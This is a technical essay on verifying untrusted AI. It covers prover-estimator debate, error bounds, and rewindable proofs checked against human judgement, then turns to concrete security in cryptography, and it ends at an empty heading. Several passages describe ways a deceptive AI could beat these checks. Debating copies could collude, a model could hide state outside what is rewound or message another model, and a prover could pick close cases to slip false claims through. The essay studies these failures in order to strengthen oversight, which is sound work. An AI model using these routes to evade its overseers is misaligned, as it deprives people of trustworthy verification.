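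*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* sketches a countermeasure in which Bob challenges Alice to solve a related problem that he has built so that he knows the answer. For example, he could multiply two primes he has chosen and ask her which range contains a factor of the product. If she can't tell, nobody should trust her claims about ranges. The approach works for only some problems.

### Prover-estimator debate

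Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras responded by making Bob's job easier. In prover-estimator debate, he gives probabilities instead of having to find the error, and Alice scores points by showing that those probabilities are wrong.

1. Alice answers the question "yes" or "no". Bob gives a probability that the answer is "yes", and a trusted random number generator draws an answer with that probability. Alice gets a small opening reward if the draw matches her answer.
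2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, about right or too low. She then breaks the claim into q subclaims, which a fixed rule combines into a verdict on the claim.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the answers to the subclaims. The generator draws a set of answers from them, and the rule turns these into a verdict of 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no".
4. If Alice said "too low", she receives the verdict minus Bob's earlier probability, multiplied by the stake for that round. If she said "too high", she receives the opposite amount, and if she said "about right", nothing. Bob loses whatever she gains.
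5. Alice picks one subclaim and the debate continues on it, with a higher stake.
6. After d rounds, the remaining claim is simple enough for a person, whose judgement replaces the simulated verdict.

Suppose Alice splits a false claim into 12 subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can give each subclaim a 1 in 12 chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is only slightly off. His estimate is further off for the false subclaim, but she can't reliably predict which one that is, so she gains almost nothing. She also tends to miss the opening reward, because Bob knows that the main claim is false and gives it a low probability.

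The rising stakes protect an honest Alice from a dishonest Bob. Suppose the true answer is "no" and Bob gives "yes" a probability of 40%. If his probabilities for the subclaims are accurate, the simulated verdict is "no", and Alice collects 0.4 times the stake. To avoid this, he has to misstate his probabilities for the subclaims too. Suppose the rule means that an error of 0.4 in the verdict requires an error of at least 0.1 in some subclaim. Alice picks that subclaim, and if the stake is now four times as high, Bob loses as much from an error of 0.1 as he would have from the original 0.4. He can shrink his error to 0.025 in the next round, but the stake will have quadrupled again. Whenever he returns to the truth, or a person supplies it, he loses the same amount, which is four times what he saved on the opening reward by lying.

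### Provability and stability

The honest side of this argument needs two conditions. The first is provability, meaning Alice has a strategy that correctly answers the question and every subclaim that can come up in the decomposition. The second is stability, meaning that if Bob's probability for each subclaim is off by at most e, the probability of the verdict is off by at most ρ × e. The stability constant ρ was 4 in the example above, and the stakes grow by the same factor each round.

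*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* explains the constant ρ with a majority vote over published papers, two thirds of which Alice says support a claim. If the claim is false, at least a sixth of all the papers don't support it, even though she says they do. These are at least a quarter of the supposed supporters, so checking one supposed supporter at random has at least a 1 in 4 chance of exposing her, and ρ is 4. If she says only 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single misreported paper could reverse the verdict, and ρ is 50.

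With 12 subclaims and a rule that more than half must be true, the values are:

| True subclaims | Changes needed to reverse the verdict | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6 | 2 |
| 10 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 7 | 1 | 7 |

If the rule requires every subclaim to be true, one change is always enough and ρ equals q. Splitting such an argument differently doesn't help. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* gives a way to descend the tree of subclaims at random that ends at a false bottom-level claim with probability at least 1/ρ^d, wherever the errors are. If an error in any one of T steps can make the whole argument fail, as in the contract where one misplaced comma could cost millions, each step must have at least that chance of being reached. The T chances can't add up to more than 1, so ρ^d is at least T.

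The argument about ranges of factors can fail either the stability condition or the provability condition. If the number is prime, Alice can answer every subclaim correctly, so her argument is provable, but it is unstable because a single wrong answer would reverse the verdict. If the number is composite and she argues that some range contains a factor, her argument isn't provable because she doesn't know which range. An honest Alice would do better to defend a proof that the primality test works.

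Nobody knows how many of the questions people care about have stable arguments. Researchers already check for something similar in scientific reviews when they drop one study at a time to see whether the conclusion still holds.

### The theorems with numbers put in

Theorem 6.1 in the corrected version of the prover-estimator paper has two halves. Where both conditions hold, an honest Alice has an expected payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does. And for every strategy that Alice might use, there is a Bob who keeps her average payoff below

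P(Alice is correct)/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is any positive tolerance. This Bob is a circuit of size O(q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η²), with n the length of the input in bits, and each of its gates may call on Alice's own strategy.

Theorem 6.2 turns the payoffs into an error rate. It concerns a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob makes his best reply. The equilibrium can be approximate, so long as neither could gain more than α by changing strategy, with α below ε/ρ^(d+1). Here ε is a parameter that the developer chooses, and the theorem's conclusion is that Alice answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε. The proof shows where the five parts come from:

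error rate ≤ 2ε + (η + 2α) × ρ^(d+1).

The 2ε covers inputs on which provability or stability fails. Bob's limited size adds another ε when η is set to ε/ρ^(d+1), and the imperfect equilibrium adds at most 2ε more.

The table below compares two arguments. The first has 2²⁰ steps, about a million, which all have to be correct. The natural approach is to halve it 20 times, so q and ρ are both 2. The second uses six levels of 12-way majority votes, each with eight true subclaims, and covers about 3 million bottom-level claims. These are different kinds of argument, because regrouping the steps of the first is not enough to produce the second. Both columns use ε = 0.01, which allows up to 5% wrong answers, and set the constant hidden by the O-notation to 1.

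| | Halving | 12-way votes |
|---|---|---|
| q, ρ, d | 2, 2, 20 | 12, 4, 6 |
| Honest payoff, 1/ρ^(d+1) | 4.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Share of inputs on which each condition may fail | 4.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 6.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Size of Bob's circuit | 2.3 × 10²¹ × n | 8 × 10²⁵ × n |

For a document of 100,000 bits, or about 12 kilobytes, the halving version needs around 2 × 10²⁶ gates, any of which could be a full run of a large AI model. Checking all million steps directly would take far less computation, so the bound doesn't help in planning a computing budget here. A trained Bob might need vastly fewer gates, since the theorem only gives a sufficient size.

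The 12-way split makes the payoff 128 times larger but the circuit about 35,000 times larger. In both cases, the circuit grows with the inverse square of the error rate ε, so going from 5% wrong answers to 0.1% makes it 2,500 times larger.

In the halving version, the two conditions on the inputs, provability and stability, may each fail on only about one input in 200 million. The limit is this strict because an honest Alice gains about 5 × 10⁻⁷ on a good input, while the proof allows her to lose about 1 on a bad one. But she can always say "about right", which puts nothing at stake. If she could recognise the bad inputs and say this on them, the same proof would seem to let each condition fail on about 1% of inputs. This relaxation isn't in the paper, and it requires a model that can detect when its own arguments are unreliable.

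### Which terms could shrink

The factor 2^(3q) comes from the way the proof builds Bob, who needs a probability for each of the 2^q possible patterns of answers to the q subclaims. The proof starts with equal probabilities and corrects them until no test available to Alice can tell them apart from the truth by more than a small margin. It then bounds the number of corrections. This shows that a good Bob exists, but no developer could build him this way because each correction requires knowing the true answers.

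Chen, Chung and Liao (2018), in *On the Complexity of Simulating Auxiliary Input*, studied a related problem in cryptography, in which a simulator must produce ℓ bits that a family of tests can't distinguish from the real ones. They built a simulator whose complexity relative to the tests grows as 2^ℓ/ε², where their ε is the margin by which the tests may succeed. They also proved that, up to logarithmic factors, no simulator can do better if it uses the tests as black boxes and meets a mild restriction. If the analogy holds, the factor 1/η² would probably stay, but 2^(3q) could fall to about 2^q. That would make the 12-way circuit 17 million times smaller, at about 5 × 10¹⁸ × n.

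The d² factor comes from dividing the tolerance η among the rounds, and is only 400 or 36 here. The factor 1/η² equals ρ^(2(d+1))/ε², so it reflects both the proof technique and the assumption about the argument. Some dependence on ρ^d is unavoidable, because ρ^d measures how well a few errors can be hidden in a large argument. The square is avoidable, but removing it took a different protocol.

### An average error at equilibrium

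The 5% in the example is only an average. If 5% of the questions are about drug interactions, Alice could get every one of them wrong and everything else right without violating the theorem. The bound also does not cover a different set of questions.

The bound holds only at equilibrium. An equilibrium error of α can add as much as 2α × ρ^(d+1) to the error rate, which is about 4.2 million times α in the halving version and 33,000 times α in the 12-way version. If Alice could still gain one millionth of a point by changing strategy, the halving version's bound would exceed 100% and be useless, while the 12-way version's would rise by about 3 percentage points.

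The paper suggests that developers can tell whether training has succeeded from Alice's average payoff, since dishonesty pushes it below a known threshold. This works in principle even if the developer isn't sure that provability and stability hold, because the limit on a dishonest Alice's payoff depends on neither. In practice, it may be hard to tell whether the average is above or below the threshold. If payoffs in single debates had a standard deviation of 0.01, it would take about 440 million debates to reduce the standard error to the size of the honest payoff in the halving version, and about 27,000 in the 12-way version. Multiplying all the rewards wouldn't help, because the noise would grow too.

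In addition, a high payoff is evidence of honesty only if Bob is playing close to his best reply. The paper therefore recommends updating Bob several times for each update to Alice. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained small language models this way, but the models did not reach the honest equilibrium. The theorem also assumes that Bob can use any ability Alice has, which is plausible if they are copies of one model but not if Alice is much stronger.

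### The correction to the main theorem

The main theorem in the first preprint, from 2025, contained a mistake, which the July 2026 version corrects. That is one reason to allow for mistaken proofs when estimating risk. The first version claimed an honest payoff of about 1/n, with no penalty for a more sensitive argument, and an error rate below 4ε.

It also defined stability differently. Bob's probability for each subclaim had to be within e of the truth regardless of the answers to earlier subclaims, and the resulting error in the verdict had to be less than ρ × e, with ρ below 1. The theorem used ρ = 1/2, so errors had to shrink as they moved up the tree. The corrected definition limits only the overall probability for each subclaim and allows Bob's errors to be correlated.

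Suppose the verdict is a majority vote over three true subclaims, and Bob is off by 1 percentage point on each. Under the old definition, two unlikely events have to coincide to reverse the verdict, which happens about 0.03% of the time. Under the new one, Bob can give each of the three possible pairs of subclaims a 0.5% chance of being false together. Each subclaim is still off by only 1 point, but the verdict is wrong 1.5% of the time, so the constant ρ is 1.5. If some change in the answers would reverse the verdict, ρ is at least 1, because Bob can make all of those changes at once.

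This affects how much independent evidence can help. The first version included a theorem that majority votes can make any argument stable if each human judgement in it has enough independent pieces of supporting evidence. These votes fail when errors are correlated. If an argument has T steps that must all hold, and each is decided by a vote, an error in any of the T groups of evidence can still make the argument fail, so ρ^d is still at least T. To benefit from independence under the new definition, a protocol would need a way to stop Bob from claiming that the pieces of evidence fail together.

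The first version was also much less practical than it looks from its notation. For arguments of length n², the number of subclaims per claim, q, is constant for a fixed ε, but it is of order 2 × (8/ε)². If ε = 0.01 and the hidden constant factor is 1, q is 1.28 million, and the factor 2^(2q) in the size of Bob's circuit has about 770,000 digits.

### A guarantee for each question

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, from October 2026, covers the same class of problems with a simpler protocol. Alice breaks the claim into subclaims and states an answer to each. Bob computes ρ for her answers, and Alice loses if it is above an agreed limit. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues on that subclaim. A person judges the last claim. Bob never has to estimate whether any subclaim is true.

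If Alice's original answer is right and she has a suitable argument, she can always win. If it is wrong, she loses with probability at least 1/ρ^d in each run, whatever she does. This bound has no hidden constant and holds for every question, not just on average. Honesty is also a dominant strategy, so neither debater needs to know or predict the other's strategy to play well.

For the halving version, the bound on the chance of catching a false claim is about one in a million per run. A 99% chance of catching it would take 4.8 million runs, more than the number of steps in the argument. The bound for the 12-way version is higher, at 1 in 4,096 per run, so about 19,000 runs give a 99% chance, far fewer than the 3 million bottom-level claims. Bob's calculation with 12 subclaims is easy for any computer.

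Repetition also makes the training target easier to reach. With one run per question, a wrong answer can lower Alice's chance of winning by as little as 1/4,096, so an equilibrium error of α could allow an error rate of 4,096 × α. If she has to survive all 19,000 runs to win, a wrong answer lowers her chance of winning by at least 0.99, and the error rate is at most about 1.01 × α. Repetition requires more computing and judging on each question.

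The theorem assumes that the person who judges the claim at the bottom of the debate never makes a mistake. If people misjudge 1% of these claims, an honest Alice would lose about 190 of the 19,000 runs. Asking several people whenever the first rules against her would remove most random errors, but not errors that people share. Bob could save human time by predicting the judgements himself and calling on a person only once, for a claim he expects to win. But a dishonest Bob could then search the 19,000 claims for one that people tend to get wrong.

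The paper also proves that this protocol is close to the best possible. If every step of an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ and all its bottom-level questions differ, Bob and the judge together must consult human judgement at least (1 − 2ε) × ρ^d times to reach the right verdict with error at most ε. For the 12-way version with a 1% error, the minimum is about 4,000 times, compared with the protocol's 19,000. Bob's predictions of human answers count towards this total, so it is a minimum for computing power more than for human time.

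This result supports what Barnes and Christiano concluded from debates between people. The protocol is a random search for flaws, with carefully chosen probabilities, and within this model no cleverer search can do much better. The lower bound depends on treating human judgement as a black box. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* leaves open whether a protocol could beat this bound by relaxing that assumption, or by exploiting the limits on Alice's computing power.

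## Proofs that state their error probability and trust no debater

Every protocol so far relies on one debater to argue for the truth, and the soundness error s applies only if it does. If a liar's opponent might not play honestly, the bound on the chance of accepting a false claim becomes

P(the opponent doesn't play honestly) + s.

Suppose a developer trains two copies of one model to debate, and there is a 1% chance that the copies have learned to let each other's false claims pass. The bound is then at least 1%, even if s is one in a trillion. Repeating the debate doesn't lower the 1%, because the same opponent takes part each time. The theorems about debate give no way to calculate this chance.

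At the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Chen and colleagues presented proofs that remove this term for some computations. In these proofs, a single AI that is free to lie has to convince a verifier. The verifier runs a fixed checking procedure and can consult human judgement, again modelled as an oracle.

### Why some computations have no such proof

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) proved in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* that this approach can't work for every computation. They consider a random oracle, which answers each new query at random and gives the same answer if the query is repeated. For any time limit t, some computation of t steps has no proof that a verifier can check with o(t) oracle queries (a number that grows more slowly than t). This holds even if the verifier may err a third of the time and has to catch only cheats with limited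 computing power.

The reason is that a cheating AI can pretend to have a different oracle. In the earlier example of a million calls, where any one answer can flip the output, the AI picks an oracle that differs from the real one at a single call and behaves exactly as an honest AI would with that oracle. A verifier that checks 1,000 of the calls has a 99.9% chance of missing the difference, and if it does, everything it sees looks like an honest proof. The theorem still allows a constant-factor saving, such as checking two thirds of the calls and accepting an error of 1/3.

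So a proof needs some further assumption, just as debate assumes an honest opponent. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proposes an oracle that attaches a digital signature to each answer, so that the verifier can check the signature instead of repeating the query. This replaces trust in an opponent with trust in the signer, who must sign only genuine answers and keep the signing key secret. If the oracle is a doctor, the doctor still has to answer every question in the computation and sign each answer, so signatures save the verifier's time but don't reduce the amount of human judgement needed.

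### The robustness fraction β

Chen and colleagues instead restrict the computation. A computation is β-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction β of the oracle's answers change. The papers write ε for this fraction. If later questions depend on earlier answers, changing one answer can change the questions that follow. In that case, an answer counts as wrong only if it is wrong for the question the computation actually reaches.

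In a vote where 80% of 1,000 people say "yes", a cheat has to alter about 300 answers to reverse the result, so β is about 0.3. If 51% say "yes", β is about 0.01.

Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural requirement when the oracle represents people, because people make mistakes and an output that a few mistakes can reverse doesn't mean much. They suggest that many tasks could become robust through redundancy, for example by asking several people and taking the majority answer.

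Redundancy can raise β only so far, however. In the earlier example, a contract is acceptable only if every clause is. With 1,000 clauses and one reader for each, changing a single answer can reverse the verdict. With 51 readers per clause, all in agreement, a cheat must change 26 of the 51,000 answers to get a bad clause through, so β is about 0.0005. More readers would barely raise it, because the cheat would still need to change only about half the answers on one clause in 1,000. A verifier that checked 1,000 random answers would miss the cheat about 60% of the time, and would use as many human judgements as one person reading every clause once.

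If the answers are fixed, debate can settle a question about this contract with a single human judgement, because an honest opponent points to the bad clause. Without an opponent, the verifier has to search for errors at random, so this kind of proof works well only when a false claim needs many errors. Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic oversight tasks are robust and how to turn the intuition about redundancy into a theory.

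### What the proofs of Chen and colleagues cost

Their cheapest protocol for robust computations works as follows.

1. The AI runs the computation, records every question to the oracle with its answer, and sends the verifier a hash of the list. A hash is a short fingerprint, and finding two lists with the same one should be infeasible.
2. The AI proves, with a standard cryptographic protocol, that it knows a list that matches the fingerprint and makes the computation return the claimed output.
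3. The verifier picks 2/β entries at random. The AI reveals them, and the verifier puts those questions to the oracle.
4. The verifier accepts if every answer agrees.

If the output is false, more than a fraction β of the answers on the list must be wrong. The chance that 2/β random checks all miss them is at most (1 − β)^(2/β), which is below 13.5%. The theorem rounds the total error up to 1/2. At β = 0.3, each run needs seven queries, so 40 successive runs would take 280 queries and reduce the stated error to 2⁻⁴⁰. The total error also includes the chance that the AI defeats the cryptography, which the theorem calls negligible but does not quantify.

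The table lists the paper's four protocols. The computation makes ℓ oracle calls in d successive levels, its circuit has depth D, and the input has length n. The error is 2^−σ in the first two rows. Õ is O-notation that also hides logarithmic factors and, here, factors for the length of questions and the strength of the cryptography.

| Condition | Oracle queries | Verifier's time | Cheats covered |
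|---|---|---|---|
| β-robust, questions don't depend on earlier answers | O(σ/β) | Õ(σ(βℓD + 1/β + n)) | all |
| β-robust | Õ(σd/β) | Õ(σd(βℓD + 1/β + n)) | all |
| β-robust | O(1/β) | Õ(1/β + n) | polynomial time only |
| Oracle is a low-degree polynomial | 1 | Õ(n) | polynomial time only |

The first two protocols work even against an AI with unlimited computing power, but they save human judgement more than computer time. For 2²⁶ calls (about 67 million), D is at least 26 if every call affects the output through two-input gates. At β = 0.3, with the hidden factors set to 1, the term βℓD alone is over 500 million steps, which is more than the number of calls to check.

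The single query in the last row also takes more work than it appears to. The verifier has to query the oracle at a random element of a finite field, which has no meaning when the oracle is human judgement. Chen and colleagues suggest a database as an example, since anyone can extend a database to a polynomial in a standard way. But the value of that polynomial at a random point is a weighted sum over all the entries, so someone has to read the entire database to answer one query.

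### Restoring the AI to an earlier state

Guan and colleagues note that a developer who oversees an AI model usually also controls the machine it runs on. The developer can save the model's state, ask a question, restore the saved state and ask a different question, and the model will have no memory of the first. Their rewindable interactive proofs use this ability to rewind the model in place of cryptography.

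1. The AI runs the computation and records all the oracle answers and intermediate values. It encodes this record with an error-correcting code, which spreads the information so that any two different records have encodings that differ in many places.
2. The AI keeps the encoded record, and the verifier saves the AI's state.
3. The verifier reads a few symbols of the encoding to check that it is close to the encoding of a record in which the given answers lead to the claimed output. Before each symbol, it restores the AI to the saved state.
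4. The verifier picks t oracle calls at random, recovers the question and answer for each from the encoding, and puts the questions to the oracle.
5. It accepts if the consistency checks pass and every answer agrees.

Without step 2, a cheating AI could use false answers when the verifier checks that the computation leads to the claimed output, and true ones when the verifier compares an answer with the oracle. Rewinding prevents this because each reply comes from the same saved state and can depend only on which symbol the verifier requests. The replies to all possible requests therefore form one fixed record, as if the AI had written it down in advance.

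Cross-examination in debate relies on a similar idea. Guan and colleagues show that, in complexity terms, rewinding one prover is as powerful as questioning several provers that can't communicate. Rewinding can be far more efficient, though. When they convert a rewindable proof with q queries and soundness error s into a proof with two separate provers, the soundness error becomes 1 − (1 − s)/q. With 100 queries, that is at least 99%, however small s was, and the verifier would need many repetitions to reduce it.

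The guarantee fails if the AI can store anything outside the state that the verifier restores. After a rewind, the AI could use a file or a message to another model to learn what the verifier had already asked. The saved state also has to include the source of the AI's random choices. Human experts could leak information too, if the AI can consult them during the proof and they remember its earlier questions. The theory excludes this by defining an oracle as a fixed function whose answers never depend on earlier questions.

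### How many answers to check

The number of human judgements follows from a short calculation. Suppose the claimed output is false but the record is consistent with it. By robustness, more than a share β of the recorded answers must be wrong. The AI fixed the record before the verifier chose its sample, so each random check has a chance below 1 − β of landing on a correct answer. The chance that t checks all do so is therefore at most

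(1 − β)^t.

(Choosing t different calls, as the protocol does, only lowers this chance.) To reduce it to 2⁻⁴¹, t must be at least 41 × ln 2 / −ln(1 − β). For β = 0.3 this is 28.42/0.3567 = 79.7, so 80 checks are enough.

| β | Checks needed for 2⁻⁴¹ |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41 |
| 0.3 | 80 |
| 0.1 | 270 |
| 0.01 | 2,828 |
| 0.001 | 28,405 |

The formula doesn't include the number of oracle calls in the computation. It also has no hidden constant, which makes this one of the few results in the field that a developer can use for planning as it stands. Human time grows as 1/β here and as K² in doubly-efficient debate. Although the two constants measure different things, a small team could handle a computation with 80 checks but not the 20 million answers in the published debate protocol.

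The theorem itself is looser, allowing a total error of 1/3, of which sampling accounts for 1/6. Six checks achieve that sampling error at β = 0.3. Getting the total error below 2⁻⁴⁰ would take 26 repetitions, or 156 checks. Guan and colleagues chose the parameters for their experiment so that a single run is enough. The sampling error is at most 2⁻⁴¹, the error from reading only part of the encoding is below 2⁻⁴², and the total is at most 2^−40.53.

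### The experiment with handwritten digits

The oracle in the experiment is a classifier with the same design and accuracy (59.4%) as the six-pixel judge from the 2018 debate paper. Given a view (six random bright pixels of an image) and a candidate digit, it returns 1 if it predicts that digit from the view.

Each circuit has one image and a set of random views of it built in. It takes a candidate digit as input and outputs 1 if more than half of the views vote for that digit. The circuits range from 2⁸ (256) to 2²⁶ oracle calls, increasing by a factor of four each time. Guan and colleagues went through the standard test images in order and kept the first 50 for which the 256-view circuit accepted the right digit and had a β of at least 1/8. One image dropped out at 2²⁴ views and three at 2²⁶ because they had too few different views.

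The table gives medians for some of the sizes. Direct evaluation means counting all the votes.

| Oracle calls in the circuit | Verifier's oracle queries | Time for direct evaluation | Verifier's time, as a multiple | AI's time, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁸ | 76 | 0.064 µs | 6,976 | 4,809 |
| 2¹⁴ | 75 | 3.73 µs | 172 | 237 |
| 2²⁰ | 76 | 238 µs | 3.97 | 64.8 |
| 2²² | 76 | 953 µs | 1.17 | 60.9 |
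| 2²⁴ | 78 | 3.83 ms | 0.39 | 59.2 |
| 2²⁶ | 80 | 15.5 ms | 0.12 | 58.8 |

The median number of queries was between 74 and 80 at every size. The median β was between 0.30 and 0.32, and the formula gives 80 queries for 0.30 and 74 for 0.32. At the largest size, the circuit made about 840,000 times as many queries as the verifier.

The verifier used less computing time than direct evaluation only when direct evaluation needed about seven million calls or more. This comparison is unfavourable to the protocol because the experimenters had computed the classifier's answers in advance, so each call was a lookup that took about a quarter of a nanosecond. If every call took a person one minute, direct evaluation of the largest circuit would take over a million hours, while the verifier's 80 queries would take 80 minutes. The protocol would therefore start to save human time once direct evaluation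 needed more than about 80 calls.

The honest prover, which has to produce and encode the full record, took about 60 times as long as direct evaluation on the larger circuits, or 0.9 seconds at the largest size. These figures don't count the work of saving and restoring the AI's state, but restoring a real model means copying its state before every query. The prover was an ordinary program written for the protocol, so the experiment doesn't test whether a language model could act as the prover.

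Guan and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and point out two limits on how far it generalises. The first is the choice of images. A median β of 0.3 means that the classifier picked the right digit on about 80% of views, far above its average of 59.4%. On an image where its accuracy was average, β would be about 0.09, and the verifier would need nearly 290 queries.

The other limit is that a verifier can estimate a majority without an AI's help. If 80% of the views give the same answer, a random sample of about 130 views gives the wrong majority with probability 2⁻⁴¹. The protocol is needed when a computation processes the answers further or when later questions depend on earlier answers, and neither is true of the circuits in the experiment.

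A second experiment, without an oracle, compared rewinding with Flock, a fast system for producing short cryptographic proofs, on batches of a standard hash function. The rewindable version's prover was 1.8 to 2.1 times faster because it doesn't have to hash its record and can run at a 40-bit security level instead of 128. It can use the lower level because a cheating prover gets only one attempt per run.

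### What an error of 2⁻⁴⁰ covers

The reported runs all had honest provers, and the verifier accepted every time. The figure of 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in 1.1 trillion, therefore comes from the proof, and no feasible number of runs could have measured it.

The guarantee applies to a specified computation, on an input for which the computation is β-robust with a known β. If an AI makes a false claim about the output, the verifier accepts it with probability at most 2⁻⁴⁰, provided the AI has no storage outside the state that the verifier restores. This bound holds even if the AI has unlimited computing power, and regardless of its aims or training. It doesn't depend on the equilibrium error, which was multiplied by millions in one of the examples for prover-estimator debate. If the verifier checks a million such claims a year, the chance that it accepts any false claim that year is below one in a million.

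The error bound is only as accurate as the value of β used to calculate it. In the experiment, Guan and colleagues calculated β exactly by counting all the votes, but a real verifier would use the protocol to avoid that work. If the verifier assumes β is 0.3 and makes 80 checks when β is really 0.1, the error probability can be as high as one in 4,600. If β is really 0.01, it can reach 45%. Close cases have a low β, so an AI looking for a false claim to make would do best to choose one.

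For votes, the verifier can avoid this problem by requiring proof of a larger majority than it needs. To confirm that a majority says "yes", it can require a proof that at least 80% do. If the true share is half or less, the AI must falsify at least 30% of the answers, so 80 checks are enough whatever the real margin is. However, true majorities below 80% go unproved. This variant follows from the published argument but isn't in the paper, and computations with many stages may not have such a margin.

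Honest AIs could also fail. The theorem's guarantee that they always succeed assumes that they can query the oracle for every answer, but in practice an AI would have to predict most of the human judgements. If it got 1% of them wrong, it would pass all 80 checks only 45% of the time. A verifier could instead make 142 checks and tolerate up to seven disagreements. At β = 0.3, this keeps the chance of missing a false claim below 2⁻⁴¹, and an honest AI with a 1% error rate would fail only about once in 9,800 runs. This is again a variation on the published protocol. It assumes that the AI's mistakes don't depend on which calls the verifier checks, and the verifier ensures this by choosing the calls at random.

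The figure of 2⁻⁴⁰ applies only to answers that the protocol checks, so it matters whether the checks take place during training or in use. Chen and colleagues and Guan and colleagues both describe them as a way to produce reliable training labels. The figure then applies to the labels, and a model trained on them can still make mistakes on new questions. To cover a million answers a year in use, the developer would have to run the protocol on each one, which at 80 one-minute judgements per answer would take 1.3 million hours of human work.

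Finally, the proof concerns the output of the computation, which may not be what people want to know. In the digit experiment, the proof shows that most views lead the classifier to guess "5", which doesn't establish that the image shows a 5. The selection excluded images that the vote got wrong. For such an image, an honest AI could prove that the vote gives the wrong digit, and the verifier would be right to accept the proof.

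The same could happen with a written procedure for deciding from a company's records which laws it has broken, an example Guan and colleagues use to motivate their work. If the procedure overlooks an exemption, or the experts it consults misunderstand one, a sound proof will confirm the mistaken verdict. Somebody also has to write the procedure first, and Chen and colleagues leave open whether any protocol could verify a task that nobody knows how to describe as a computation.

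## How cryptography turns asymptotic proofs into numbers

Guan and colleagues could pick an error of 2⁻⁴⁰ and calculate how many answers to check. Cryptographers have worked this way since the 1990s, because anyone who sells an encryption product has to choose a key length. They restate each theorem with its losses given explicitly, then use real attacks to estimate how hard the underlying mathematical problem is.

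### Why "secure" fixes no key length

The textbook definition of security uses a parameter n, usually the length of the key in bits. A scheme is secure if every polynomial-time attacker has a negligible chance of success. "Negligible" means that, for every power c, the chance falls below 1/nᶜ once n is large enough.

This definition places no requirement on any particular n. A scheme would count as secure even if anyone could instantly break it with keys of up to 10,000 bits, as long as nobody could break it with longer ones. A scheme whose best attack takes n^(log₂ n) steps also counts as secure, because that number grows faster than any polynomial. At n = 128, the attack takes 2⁴⁹ steps, or about a week on a computer that does a billion steps per second.

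Theorists accept this because it keeps proofs simple. A security proof is usually a reduction, a way to turn any successful attacker into an algorithm for a problem that experts believe is hard, such as factoring. Even if the algorithm takes n³ times as long as the attacker, it still runs in polynomial time, so the proof works. With a 2,048-bit key, though, the algorithm would take about 8.6 billion times as long as the attacker.

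### Security with the losses stated

Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway, with several co-authors, developed an alternative called concrete security. A scheme is (t, ε)-secure if no attacker that runs for at most t steps succeeds with probability above ε. Here ε bounds an attacker's chance of success and is not an error rate. A theorem then takes the form "if the hard problem is (t′, ε′)-secure, the scheme is (t, ε)-secure", with formulas relating the two pairs. The reduction is tight if t and ε are close to t′ and ε′, and loose if a large factor separates them.

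Cryptographers often combine t and ε into one number. A scheme has k bits of security if t/ε is at least 2ᵏ for every attack. By this measure, an attack that takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps and works one time in 2²⁸ counts the same as one that takes 2¹²⁸ steps and always works. Cook (2026), in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, explains that x bits of security means an attack needs as much computation as breaking the standard cipher AES with an x-bit key, so each extra bit doubles the work.

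The Full Domain Hash signature scheme shows how a loose reduction can change the key size. It uses RSA, in which anyone can raise a number to a public power e modulo a large number N, but only someone who knows the prime factors of N is supposed to be able to undo this. To sign a message, the key's owner hashes it to a number below N and undoes the power. Anyone can check a signature by raising it to the power e modulo N and comparing the result with the message's hash.

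In 1996 Bellare and Rogaway proved that a forger could be used to break RSA itself. Their proof treats the hash function as a random oracle.

1. The reduction receives a number y and has to find the x for which xᵉ = y modulo N, without the private key.
2. It runs the forger and answers the forger's q hash queries itself. It picks one query at random and answers y. For each of the others it chooses a random x and answers xᵉ, so it already knows the signature on that message.
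3. If the forger asks for signatures on other messages, the reduction supplies the ones it knows. If the forger asks for a signature on the message with hash y, the reduction gives up.
4. If the forger finally forges a signature on the message with hash y, that signature is the x that the reduction needed.

The reduction has to guess which message the forger will choose, and it guesses right one time in q. It therefore turns a forger with success probability ε into an RSA solver that runs in about the same time and has success probability ε/q.

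A forger can compute hashes on its own machines, so q could be very large, say 2⁶⁰. To guarantee 128 bits of security for the signatures, RSA must then provide 188 bits. Under the formula in US government guidance for comparing key sizes, 128 bits of security requires an RSA key of about 2,900 bits, and 188 requires a key of about 7,000. Signing time grows roughly as the cube of the key length, so each signature would take about 14 times as long.

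Better proofs and designs can avoid much of this loss. Jean-Sébastien Coron showed in 2000 that the loss for the same scheme depends on how many signatures the forger sees, a number the key's owner can limit. Bellare and Rogaway had already designed a variant, PSS, that adds random bits to each signature and has an almost tight proof. The table assumes 2⁶⁰ hash queries and a billion signatures.

| Scheme and proof | Factor lost | RSA key that guarantees 128 bits |
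|---|---|---|
| Full Domain Hash, 1996 proof | 2⁶⁰ | about 7,000 bits |
| Full Domain Hash, Coron's proof | 2.7 billion | about 4,700 bits |
| PSS | about 1 | about 2,900 bits |

Losses also matter when theorists show that two problems are equally hard. In a discrete logarithm problem, an attacker sees g and gᵃ and must find a. In the Diffie–Hellman problem, the attacker sees gᵃ and gᵇ and must compute gᵃᵇ, which would reveal a shared secret key. The subtitle of *A Little Advice Suffices* (2026) states that Diffie–Hellman "is as hard as" discrete logarithm. With a hint that points to one suitable curve for each group, the reduction takes polynomial time. Without the hint, it takes about 2⁶² steps for a 256-bit group, ignoring lower-order terms. So if discrete logarithms take 2¹²⁸ steps, the reduction without the hint guarantees only about 2⁶⁶ steps for Diffie–Hellman.

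### The dispute over loose proofs

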